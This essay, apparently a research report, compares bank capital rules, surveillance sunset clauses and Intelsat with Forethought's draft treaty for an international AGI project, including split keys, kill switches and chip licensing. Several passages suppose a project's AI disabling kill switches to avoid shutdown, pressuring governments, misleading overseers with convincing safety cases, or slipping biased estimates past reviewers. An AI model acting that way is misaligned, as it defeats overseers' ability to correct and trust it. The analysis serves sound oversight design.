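The best-known complaint about rigidity concerns the market for US government debt. The largest US banks had to meet a group-wide leverage ratio of 5%, the standard 3% plus an extra 2%. When a bank buys Treasury bonds from a client, its total assets grow, so the ratio requires more capital even though the bonds carry almost no risk of default.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors around the world sold Treasury bonds to raise cash. Dealers, many of them owned by large banks, struggled to absorb the sales, and trading became difficult in a market that is normally the world's easiest to trade in. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of Treasury bonds in about four weeks. On 1 April it announced that large banking groups could temporarily leave Treasury bonds and deposits at the Fed out of their total assets. The exemption ended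 on schedule on 31 March 2021, although banks had asked for an extension.

It is hard to say how much of the strain the ratio caused, because the sales were so large that dealers might have struggled under any rules. Still, regulators suspended part of the limit during its first real emergency because they judged that it was discouraging useful activity.

In November 2025, US regulators permanently replaced the extra 2% with half of a surcharge that depends on how much damage a bank's failure could do to the financial system. They capped this new add-on at 1% for the banks inside each group. The total for the groups themselves falls from 5% to roughly 3.5% to 4.25%. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025), the agencies wanted to stop discouraging low-risk business such as trading Treasuries. Officials estimated that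 the groups' overall capital requirements would fall by $13 billion, or less than 2% (ABA Banking Journal, 2025), but the leverage requirement for their subsidiary banks fell much further. Banks could adopt the new rule from January 2026, and it became mandatory in April.

Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) reproduces official figures that show how the change affected the limit. The leverage requirement for the largest US groups fell from 99% of their risk-based requirement to about 77%. The leverage ratio is now a backstop that would constrain these groups only if risk weights fell much further.

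Judging by Haldane and Madouros's estimates, the new US minimum is reasonable for identifying weak banks but well below what would have prevented the bank failures in the crisis. They estimated that a minimum of about 4% would have best separated the large banks that failed from those that survived, and that preventing the failures would have taken more than 7%. The comparison is rough because the definitions have changed since then.

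### A floor beneath the models

The output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, lets banks keep their models but limits how far the models can lower required capital. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with its approved models and once with the standard weights, and the total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard one. In the example, required capital can't fall below 5.8, however safe the model makes the loans look. The same package set minimum values for some of the estimates that go into the models.

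The floor limits the damage from failed review even if no supervisor detects the failure. But a bank whose loans deserve the full standard weight can still cut its capital by 27.5% by using a model that understates their risk. The floor also weakens the reward for lending safely, because a bank whose loans deserve a weight of 50% has to hold 5.8 when 4 would have been enough.

Basel II had already set a temporary floor at 80% of the old requirement, and a 2010 US law set one at 100%, so large American banks calculate their capital both ways and must meet the stricter result. The European Union began phasing in the new Basel floor at 50% in January 2025 and is due to reach the full 72.5% in 2030. Britain chose to start in January 2027.

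In March 2026, US regulators instead proposed that the biggest banks stop using internal models to set capital for credit risk and use a single set of standard weights. The banks' own judgement would still play some part. According to Debevoise, a loan to a company would get a weight of 65% if the bank's internal rating system classed the company as investment grade. On a loan of 100, that would cut the required capital from 8 to 5.2. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* adds that the proposal leaves out the output floor for trading risk, which departs from the international standard and might encourage other countries to relax their own rules.

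The agencies estimate that these proposals, together with changes to the Fed's stress tests, would lower the largest groups' core capital requirements by 4.8%. The Fed finalised changes to the stress tests in September. Its head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote on the new capital rules by the end of the year, as Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman*.

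### From banks to an AI project

A limit on AI could repeat the mistake of Basel II if the body being overseen supplies the estimate that sets the limit. Suppose a treaty capped the computing power an AI project could use but counted "low-risk" computing at a discount, and the project's own systems decided what was low-risk. Reviewers would approve the classification method in advance, as German supervisors approved the banks' models. The German evidence suggests that the project would gradually classify more of its work as low-risk, especially new work that nobody could compare with an earlier assessment. Counting every chip-hour equally would avoid this, as would a partial discount with a floor that kept the counted total from falling below a fixed share of the raw total.

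The banking evidence also suggests that overseers should expect pressure to loosen a limit that works. Large banks gain from a lower required leverage ratio, and they had a respectable argument for one, which regulators eventually accepted. An AI project that produced new medicines or weapons for its member governments would have an even better argument for loosening its limits, and its own AI systems could help make it.

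Bank supervisors have some advantages that overseers of an AI project would lack. There are thousands of banks, they fail fairly often, and most failures are survivable. Haldane and Madouros could study 37 failures among large banks and 442 among the rest, and Behn and colleagues could study many thousands of loans with known outcomes. A single AI project would provide no group of survivors to compare with the failures. Its overseers would have to set a limit before seeing what happens when it is too low. Bank regulators have had many chances to correct their figures and still disagree about whether the leverage ratio should be nearer 3% or 7%.

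Bankers and their supervisors are also much more alike than an AI and its overseers would be. They often have the same training and move between the same jobs, and a good supervisor with enough time could work through a loan file and see why the borrower was a poor risk. The German supervisors lacked time and data more than understanding, yet banks with ordinary human staff still got risk models with a large bias past them. An AI system far more capable than its reviewers should find that easier. It should also be better than any bank at finding ways around a fixed ratio, and we can't tell from the banking record whether the ratio or the model reviews would weaken faster.

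## A draft treaty for an international AGI project: divided computing power and divided votes

The most concrete design so far for limits on an international AI project is a draft treaty from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of democracies jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts. Governments would divide the project's computing power, its votes and access to its model weights. The author calls the case for the project tentative and is sure that many of the details are wrong. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, the author says he or she has since become more hesitant, partly because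 ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), an earlier and less detailed plan, proposed a single, highly secure facility with the sole right to build advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else, and the paper suggested 10^24 FLOP as the limit. It set aside whether governments would ever agree to this. It also gave no voting rules, so we can't tell who could have stopped the facility from doing something dangerous.

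Forethought's project would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Forethought wants one project instead of several rivals so that the developers could slow down at dangerous moments, and it wants no single country to control the result. Members would need the project's approval to train very large models of their own. The treaty would be interim, with permanent arrangements due by 2045.

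### How the votes add up

Votes would follow equity, the share of the project that each member owns. The United States would get 52%, and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that had kept to the rules on training and had not attacked members. Other members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy some of it too, but only countries would have votes.

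Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought accepts this because it doubts that the United States would join on weaker terms. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the vote. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, setting limits on the values it learns, and amending the treaty.

The draft doesn't make clear which equity counts when members work out two-thirds. The table shows why this matters.

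| Equity that counts towards the total | US share of the vote | What the US still needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 14.7 points from other countries |
| All but the 23%, if companies bought that part | 67.5% (52 of 77) | Nothing |
| Only the founders' equity | 77.6% (52 of 67) | Nothing |

The second row could apply from the first day. If unsold equity doesn't count, the United States would start with 67.5% of the vote and keep at least two-thirds until other countries had bought more than one of the 23 unsold points. The opposite problem arises if all equity counts but only founders may vote. The nine founders together hold 67%, barely over two-thirds, so any founder with more than a third of a point could block every major decision.

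Forethought's main text also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. Six of the nine would have to consent, so the United States would need five others, and any four founders could block the decision. The appended treaty text omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote. The omission may be an oversight, but under some ways of counting, the rule is all that prevents the United States from making every decision alone, including a decision to rewrite the treaty.

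Even with the founders' rule, the United States could veto any enforcement action against itself, because enforcing the treaty is a major decision and the United States always has more than a third of the vote. Bernard Baruch tried to rule out this kind of veto in 1946. The other founders could refuse consent to the United States' future plans, but they could not vote to punish it for past actions.

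Starting a training run isn't on the list of major decisions either, so in the example of the inspectors and the early training run, the United States could approve the run alone. Members would have to adopt, by a two-thirds vote, a scaling policy that sets safety conditions for building larger models. That policy could require wider consent for large runs. The draft also doesn't define deployment. If the word covers only public release, the project could use a new model for its own research without a major vote. The OpenAI prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also an internal model.

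### Splitting a key among nine governments

If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part, so that only six founders acting together could unlock them. The practical way to do this is to encrypt the weights with a single secret key and divide the key among the founders. In its newsletter, Forethought suggests dividing it with Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979.

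In a small example of the method, three people hold shares of a key and any two of them can recover it. Suppose the key is 7. A dealer picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives each person one point on it, either (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two people can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One person alone can draw a line from their point to any possible key, so they learn nothing about the key from it. To require six founders out of nine, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree five, a curve that takes six points to determine. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026), which applies the method to factories that want to keep their data from one another, describes the same construction, with the secret as the polynomial's constant term. Real systems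 do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps a group below the threshold from learning anything about the key.

The dealer is a weak point because whoever makes the key could keep a copy. Newer methods avoid this. In the encryption scheme behind *HE-OFT* (2026), the parties generate their shares together and nobody ever holds the whole key.

Shamir's method has an unusual advantage for overseers who may be outmatched, because its secrecy doesn't depend on a calculation being too hard for the attacker. Five points on the curve fit every possible key equally well, so no amount of intelligence could work out the right key from them. An attacker would have to break the encryption on the weights, hack the computers that store the shares, or persuade the people who guard them.

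The key shares also distribute power differently from the votes. Nine founders can form 84 groups of six, and 28 of those groups leave out the United States. Six allies with a copy of the encrypted file could unlock a model against American wishes, although they could never win a vote without American support. The United States might insist on a key that always requires its share, but then it could keep every model locked.

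### Running a model exposes its weights

An AI system produces an answer by multiplying numbers derived from the question by its weights. The chips that do this normally need the weights in readable form, so a model in daily use sits unlocked in a data centre's memory. Training also exposes the weights, because it keeps changing them for weeks or months. Forethought proposes hiring one or more companies to do the training, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are all American or American-owned. The contractor's machines would therefore hold the readable weights before the founders had locked them.

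Half the project's computing power would be in the United States, and half in other founding countries. If six founders unlocked a model for general use and the US government then took over the data centres on its own soil, it would have half the project's chips and a working copy of the model. The other founders could keep later models locked, but they could not lock this one again. The United States might not need the project's chips, since American companies own huge numbers of other chips and running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it.

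The split key therefore protects stored models much better than running ones. MAGIC would have dealt with the host problem by choosing a neutral country, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggested Singapore. A small host would be less tempted to seize the project but also less able to defend it against a larger country. Because everything would be in one place, a single seizure would take the whole project.

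Researchers are working on ways to run a model without exposing its weights. One approach splits the weights into random-looking shares and has two parties compute with them jointly, so neither sees the actual values. *SecureRouter* (2026) uses this method and assumes that both parties follow the procedure honestly, even if they try to learn what they can from it. A government that had seized a data centre would probably not follow the procedure. These methods are also much slower than ordinary computing.

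Another approach gives each participant a different part of the model. An attacker might collect the parts one at a time under different identities, so *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes repeatedly changing the weights in a way that keeps the model's answers the same but makes parts taken at different times incompatible. If founders used this method, a country with half the chips might hold half the model's layers, but not a working model. It could still try to train replacements for the missing layers, and the paper measures protection by how much computing power that would take compared with training the model from scratch. But every answer would have to pass through chips in several countries, which would make the model slower.

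### Kill switches and the trouble with using them

Forethought's other protection against a seizure is a set of data-centre kill switches that the leaders of all nine founders could use. If the United States took sole control after the project had built AGI, other founders could shut the machines down. The draft doesn't specify whether a switch would pause the chips or destroy them, or whether a founder could act alone.

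If any one of the nine founders can shut the project down alone, a single founder's error can cause a wrongful shutdown. If each founder had a 2% chance every year of using its switch wrongly, whether through a hacker, a mistake or a reckless leader, the project would have about a 17% chance of a wrongful shutdown each year. Requiring two founders to act together would reduce that to about 1.3%, provided that their errors were independent. But a founder that detected a seizure would then have to convince another government before the host cut the connection.

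A founder could also demand concessions in return for not using its switch. Forethought thinks the United States might refuse to accept the switches, and suggests letting each founder own a fixed share of the chips and destroy only those. This would limit the damage a reckless founder could do, but also the damage an honest one could do, because the United States would keep its share even if all eight other founders destroyed theirs.

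Remote switches also conflict with ordinary security measures. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a plan for an AGI project under the US government, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes cutting the data centres off from outside networks. This would rule out remote shutdown, so the president would have to order a halt through a designated person inside the project. In Forethought's project, the equivalent person at an American site would be within reach of American police. The project's own AI might also try to disable the switches to avoid shutdown, or take control of a founder's switch to put pressure on that founder.

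Chips that need regular licence renewals would solve part of this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes designs in which each chip needs a signed licence and stops working properly, or slows to about 1% of its normal speed, when the licence expires. A host that seized a data centre and cut its cables could use the chips normally only until their licences expired. If each renewal needed six founders' signatures, no single founder could stop the project by refusing to sign, but any four could.

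Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for pauses suggests another way to balance sabotage against delay. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. A treaty could apply a similar rule to its founders, for example by letting one government halt the data centres for a day, two for a week, and four for as long as they liked. A false alarm would then stop work for a day. In a real seizure, the halt would give the other founders a day to react, provided the switch still worked.

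### Chips that check for signatures

ARIA, a British research agency, commissioned three reports on chips that could enforce such rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. The second processor could refuse to start a large training run until several governments had signed for it. It could also encrypt a model whenever it left the case, so that only approved chips could read it. This encryption would fix much of the weakness at the host's data centres.

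If someone tried to break into the case, the chip would erase its secrets and could disable itself permanently. The designers gave this mechanism no remote trigger, so that nobody could use it to attack the chips from a distance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that the case only needs to reveal tampering if its purpose is to check what a chip has done. To enforce rules on what the chip does in future, the chip must be able to disable itself before an attacker gets past them.

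Governments would still have to agree on who signs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a small group of major states should each have to approve any change to the chips' rules. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and the chips would then lock until their owners installed a new set. Any one state could therefore threaten to let the chips lock by withholding its approval. To prevent this, a majority could extend the old rules while talks continued. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting, say, six of nine states change the rules, but they expect major states to resist this because the others could combine against them.

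The number of signatures required also affects how often the project could act quickly when it should. Suppose an urgent repair to a dangerous model needs the founders' consent, and each of the nine founders has an 80% chance of correctly agreeing. If they decide independently, at least six would sign about 91% of the time, but all nine would sign only about 13% of the time. A unanimity rule protects better against bad decisions but is much more rigid.

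Aarne and Petrie describe a worse failure than deadlock. One state might secretly bypass the restrictions on its own chips and then refuse to sign any update, leaving the others with the old rules or locked chips while it continued unrestricted. They therefore think an agreement might be more stable if the chips only reported what they had done and governments decided how to respond. If one side broke the agreement, the other could stop complying at once, without first unlocking its chips. They make an exception for violations that could do decisive damage within hours. Otherwise, their argument supports a form of review rather than an automatic limit, at least between rival states that can both read the reports.

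Inspectors would also need to know that the chips contained no hidden flaws. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if a factory slipped 1,000 compromised chips into its output and inspectors took apart one chip in every 1,000, they would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised chip. This would deter anyone who needed thousands of altered chips for a secret training run, but it would do much less to prevent the theft of model weights. Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a model, and the same sampling would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

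Nobody has built the whole system. *flex HEGs memo* (July 2024) forecast that a concerted research effort would produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Ansari surveyed 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware and placed multi-party approval of training runs in the least developed category, "speculative", with no prototype. Designers had not worked out how to manage the keys, what to do when a government fails to answer, or how to choose the governments. Off-switches built into chips were closer to ready but still needed research. Ansari cited an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which a chip would need to enforce a limit on training, and another four years to deploy it widely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) reported that most proposals for enforcement on chips were still policy ideas, not designs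 engineers could build.

Protecting a running model is difficult too. Nvidia's H100 chip can already run a program in a protected area that even the chip's owner can't read. Ansari found that this worked for single chips but wasn't ready for the hundreds or thousands that a large training run needs. Older chips are another problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that they would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

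American policy currently focuses on a simpler measure, checking where chips are. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location checks as a key proposal for enforcing export controls, and Congress is considering a bill that would require them. The chip industry's trade association called the requirement potentially infeasible, but according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could do it. Location checks could help founders confirm that half the project's chips were outside the United States, but they would not prevent those chips from running without six signatures.

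### Nine signatures and one adviser

A chip can check that six founders have signed, but it can't determine whether their decision was right. *Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the signing key is the real authority over a licensed chip, because the hardware can't judge whether a use of AI has caused harm. The value of the nine signatures therefore depends on the nine governments deciding separately.

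Dividing the votes might not prevent an unsafe deployment. If the project had a monopoly on the most capable AI, its systems would be the best available source of advice on whether to deploy the next one. Suppose a model is unsafe, and each of the nine founders, relying on its own experts, has a 30% chance of wrongly approving it. If they decide independently, the chance that six or more approve is only about 2.5%. If all nine rely on the same AI, and it has a 30% chance of misleading them, the chance of approval is 30%, the same as if one founder decided alone.

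Most of this effect would remain if only five of the nine founders followed the project's AI and the other four relied on their own experts. An unsafe model would then win approval about 23% of the time, because the five would need only one more signature. If only three followed the AI, the figure would be about 8%. This is only an illustration and leaves out the separate vote by equity, but it suggests that founders should care about who advises the others as well as about their own advisers.

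The founders would be more independent when a decision concerned their own interests. The Netherlands doesn't need to understand a model to object to sole American control of it, and an AI adviser would struggle to persuade all eight other founders to give up their power. Split authority should therefore work better against a government trying to take over the project than against a model with hidden flaws. Even so, eight allies that depend on American trade and military protection might give in to pressure, and the United States would need to win over only five of them.

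In the US government plan, Hastings-Woodhouse would bar the official who carries out pause orders from contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A key-holder who only had to confirm that certain conditions had been met could follow the same rule. If the key-holder had to decide whether a model was safe, isolation would cut off much of the relevant evidence, and someone else would have to examine the model and report on it. Founders could use older AI systems from outside the project as advisers, but these would be less capable than the model under review.

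### A board that must approve each step

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal relies on expert approval, whereas Forethought's relies on governments. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority over the project. The board would decide whether the project could train a model at a new scale or use a new model for particular kinds of research. It would meet at fixed checkpoints, such as before training and before internal use. Each time, a project team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. Irreversible steps would need more than a simple majority.

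The board would have power over starting a large training run and using a model inside the project, two decisions that Forethought's list of major votes doesn't cover. The default is also stricter, because the project stops if the team can't make a convincing safety case, even if nobody has found anything wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more capable than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

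This puts the burden of proof on the body under review, which helps when board members know that they can't follow an argument, because they can refuse consent. But if the project's AI wrote an unsound safety case that seemed convincing, the members might approve it with confidence, much like the inspectors faced with page 212. Hastings-Woodhouse would reduce this danger with a structural limit meant to keep review possible, a hard cap on how much internal AI could speed up the project's research. She reasons that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

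The board would offer much less protection against the danger that most concerns Forethought, a country or small group using the project to seize power. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board as far as possible to technical safety, and she leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside her report. She does want a plan for a coup by people inside the project using its AI, and suggests emergency shutdown and military intervention. Both would depend on the US government, so they would be of little use if its leaders were behind the coup. Under Forethought's treaty, other countries would at least have half the chips and a share of the key.

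## Expiry dates: the first Intelsat agreement and US surveillance law

Forethought modelled its draft treaty on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat as an alternative to the usual models, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Intelsat's members began in 1964 with an interim agreement and a deadline for replacing it, and members of Forethought's proposed organisation would do the same. Such a deadline is a weak form of sunset clause. The US Congress has put stronger sunset clauses on surveillance powers that most of its members know little about.

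A law normally stays in force until legislators vote to repeal it, which usually takes evidence that something has gone wrong. With a sunset clause, the law expires unless they vote to renew it, so overseers who can't tell whether the body it empowers has behaved well can refuse renewal without proving that it has behaved badly.

The default matters most when several parties have to agree. Suppose a programme depends on the House, the Senate and the president, and each independently has a 70% chance of supporting it. Under a permanent law, the programme ends only if all three oppose it, which has about a 3% chance of happening. Under a sunset clause, it ends unless all three support it, so the chance that it ends is about 66%. In practice, a sunset clause often leads to a bargain, because supporters who are short of votes offer changes to win them.

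### What Comsat held and what it gave up

The American member of Intelsat was Comsat, a private company set up under a 1962 law. Comsat managed the whole system and began with 61% of the shares and votes. Western Europe had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the treaty text, limited later members to a combined 17%. Comsat's share could therefore never fall below 50.6%, close to the 52% that Forethought would give the United States.

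Important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus another 12.5 points, so Western Europe could block them by voting together. But if members had not agreed within 60 days on the satellites, budgets, contracts or launches for the first global system, 8.5 extra points were enough. Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply exactly that many without European support.

Other governments accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Europe had little satellite industry in 1964 and hoped to bargain from a stronger position later. The agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and a conference within three months of that report. It aimed to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970. But the interim terms would continue until permanent ones replaced them, so if the talks failed, Comsat would keep its majority and its job as manager.

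Negotiations opened in Washington in February 1969 and lasted until 1971. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late. According to Wikipedia's history of Intelsat, the hardest issue was moving management from a national company to the organisation itself.

The United States gave up considerable power under the permanent agreement. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, however much it had invested. Comsat could also no longer block a decision alone, because nearly all the other board members acting together could overrule it. Each member's share now depended on its use of the system, so Comsat's would shrink as traffic grew elsewhere. Comsat kept a six-year contract to run the satellites, and Intelsat's own staff took over by the end of the 1970s.

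The deadline can't explain all of this, since Comsat lost nothing when it was missed. It guaranteed the other members a conference, but their bargaining power came from the United States wanting a single global system and needing them to stay in it. Every international call needed a ground station at both ends, and European countries were starting to build satellites of their own. The deadline was useful because it reopened the terms after the weaker members had become stronger.

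### Who would be stronger five years after AGI

Forethought's draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Unlike the Intelsat agreement, the draft has no provision for what happens if the members miss that deadline. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States would keep its 52% and have little reason to hurry.

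Waiting helped the other members of Intelsat, but it might weaken the United States' allies in an AGI project. The Netherlands currently makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, and Forethought lists threatening to withhold them as one way allies could push the United States into an agreement. Five years of work by AGI might help American companies replace those machines. The allies would still have half the project's computing power and their shares of the key to its models, but both would matter less if the United States could build a comparable system alone.

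The starting date also requires judgement. If members disagreed about whether the project had built AGI, an expert committee would decide. A project that benefited from its interim terms would have a reason to argue that its systems were not yet AGI. The committee would depend on the project for much of its evidence, whereas anyone can check whether a fixed date such as 2045 has arrived.

Settling the permanent terms before AGI would avoid these problems, but Forethought doesn't want to lock in major decisions early, when people know least. A better compromise might be to keep the interim period and add a default that the strongest member dislikes. For example, if the members hadn't agreed on new terms by the deadline, the American share could fall below a third, ending the US veto over major decisions. The United States would then need a deal as much as its allies did, but it would be harder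 to persuade it to sign such a treaty.

### Section 215 and the phone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act. Its Section 215 let the government get orders from a secret court for "any tangible thing" connected with a terrorism or foreign intelligence investigation. Earlier law had covered only four kinds of business records. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021), a Congressional Research Service study, traces what happened at each expiry date.

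| Date | What Congress did | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | Created the power until the end of 2005 | |
| March 2006 | Renewed it to the end of 2009, after short extensions | Government must show that records are relevant, and recipients can challenge orders |
| December 2009 to May 2011 | Extended it four times, finally to 1 June 2015 | None of importance |
| June 2015 | Let it lapse for a day, then renewed it to December 2019 | An end to bulk collection |
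| December 2019 | Extended it to 15 March 2020 | None |
| March 2020 | Let it lapse | The law returned to its October 2001 wording |

From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) used Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including who called whom and for how long. The public didn't know, and neither did many of the legislators who voted for the four extensions. The government prepared a classified description of the programme for legislators, but in 2011 the House intelligence committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House, so when the expiry date forced a vote, those members voted on a programme they didn't know about.

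In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme. The Senate blocked a bill to end bulk collection in November 2014, but passed a similar one in June 2015, when the alternative was to lose the power altogether. Other things had also changed between the votes, including an appeals court ruling in May 2015 that the programme was illegal. This is still the best evidence here that a sunset clause can force a reform. Four earlier deadlines had changed nothing, so the reform also depended on the leak.

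The new law required each order to name something specific, such as a person, an account or a device. The NSA could still get phone records linked to a suspect, but in 2018 it announced that it had received data it had no right to and would delete three years of records. By 2019 newspapers were reporting that the agency might give up the programme. The House passed a renewal bill a few days before Section 215 lapsed in March 2020. The Senate passed a different version in May, and the two chambers never reconciled them. Few people thought they were losing much by then, so the lapse is weaker evidence of how an expiry date would affect a power that an agency badly wants to keep.

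### Section 702 and the deadlines of 2026

The agencies want Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act much more. It lets them collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each person. Instead, the same secret court approves the general procedures once a year. Section 702 had about 350,000 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages between these targets and Americans, and FBI staff can search the results for an American's name without a warrant.

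The table's dates and changes up to 2024 come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

| Date | What Congress did | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | Passed a temporary forerunner, which expired in February 2008 | |
| July 2008 | Created Section 702 until the end of 2012 | Yearly court approval of the procedures |
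| December 2012 | Renewed it to the end of 2017 | None |
| January 2018 | Renewed it to the end of 2023, after a short extension | Rules for searching the data, with limits on the FBI |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years, after another short extension | More approvals for FBI searches, but wider powers to collect |
| April 2026 | Extended it to 30 April, then to 12 June | None |
| June 2026 | Let it lapse | |

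The 2024 renewal added many safeguards. FBI staff generally needed approval from a supervisor or lawyer to search for an American, and the agencies could no longer collect messages that merely mentioned a target. But supporters also used the bill to expand the programme, adding the fight against drug trafficking to its purposes and requiring more kinds of companies to help. A deadline gives everyone a chance to change the terms, including people who want the body to have more power.

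It is hard to tell how well the safeguards worked. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the FBI's own count of its searches for Americans' data, which fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Much of the fall came before the 2024 law. The FBI may have cut its searches because a difficult vote was approaching, which would support the case for the sunset clause, or it may have had other reasons. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches and that the true number could be much higher.

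In April 2026 House leaders tried to renew Section 702 for five years, then for 18 months. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Republican defections defeated both attempts and that Congress settled for two short extensions. Democrats then turned against renewal when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). The law lapsed on 12 June.

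Legislators needed no special knowledge of the programme to distrust the person who would run it. That is encouraging for outmatched overseers, who could refuse to renew an AI project's mandate because they distrusted its leaders, even if they understood nothing about its models. But a lapse of this kind is little evidence of whether the programme itself deserved to end.

### How collection outlived the law

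The agencies kept collecting after the law lapsed in June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a savings clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The court reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. Companies must still hand over messages, the court can punish those that refuse, and the law protects those that comply from being sued.

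This was deliberate. The temporary law of 2007 had a similar clause, and in 2008 the court ruled that it could still enforce orders issued before that law expired. Section 215's clause is even broader, because it lets the government keep using the old powers in any investigation that began before March 2020, and for possible offences committed before then.

Such clauses are useful because ending every investigation the moment a law expires could be dangerous, and companies need to know which orders to obey. But the clauses also let a body prepare for its own expiry. If an AI project's mandate protected work already under way, the project could start its largest training run the day before the mandate ended. The finished model would also outlast the mandate. A treaty would have to specify what happens to unfinished runs and stored models, and perhaps allow only enough time to shut them down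 safely.

A government can also look for authority outside the expired law. After September 2001, the Bush administration began collecting communications without following the procedures Congress set in 1978. In June 2026, two Senate committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap the lapse would leave. A legal expiry date restrains only those who accept that they need legal authority. It would restrain an AI project less effectively than a spy agency if the project's computers kept running after its mandate ended, but more effectively if the chips needed a new licence to keep running.

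In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore Section 702. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to restore it before the newly elected Congress arrived. One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Civil liberties groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. Attaching the renewal would also defeat much of the purpose of a sunset clause, since legislators opposed to it would have to vote against the whole defence bill.

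### Sunset clauses outside surveillance

American states have tried sunset clauses on a much larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and within five years about three dozen states had one. These laws usually set expiry dates for whole agencies. In 1982 the campaign group Common Cause looked at about 1,500 sunset reviews. Legislatures had abolished roughly one agency in five, changed about a third, and renewed most of the rest much as they were.

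These figures suggest that renewal under a sunset clause is not always automatic. They probably overstate the clauses' effect, because many of the abolished agencies were small licensing boards or had little left to do, and some would have disappeared anyway. The reviews also took a lot of work. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws.

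Texas kept its law and assigned a permanent commission to examine each agency before its expiry date. The state says it has abolished or merged more than 90 agencies since 1977. The sunset clause works there largely by ensuring that reviews happen on schedule and that legislators act on them.

Expiry dates have worked less well for emergency powers. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act in 1974 for six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for about 25 years, until a permanent law took its place. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Presidents extended the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. The president both holds the power and decides whether to renew it, so the expiry date is hardly a check.

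### When nobody dares to let a mandate lapse

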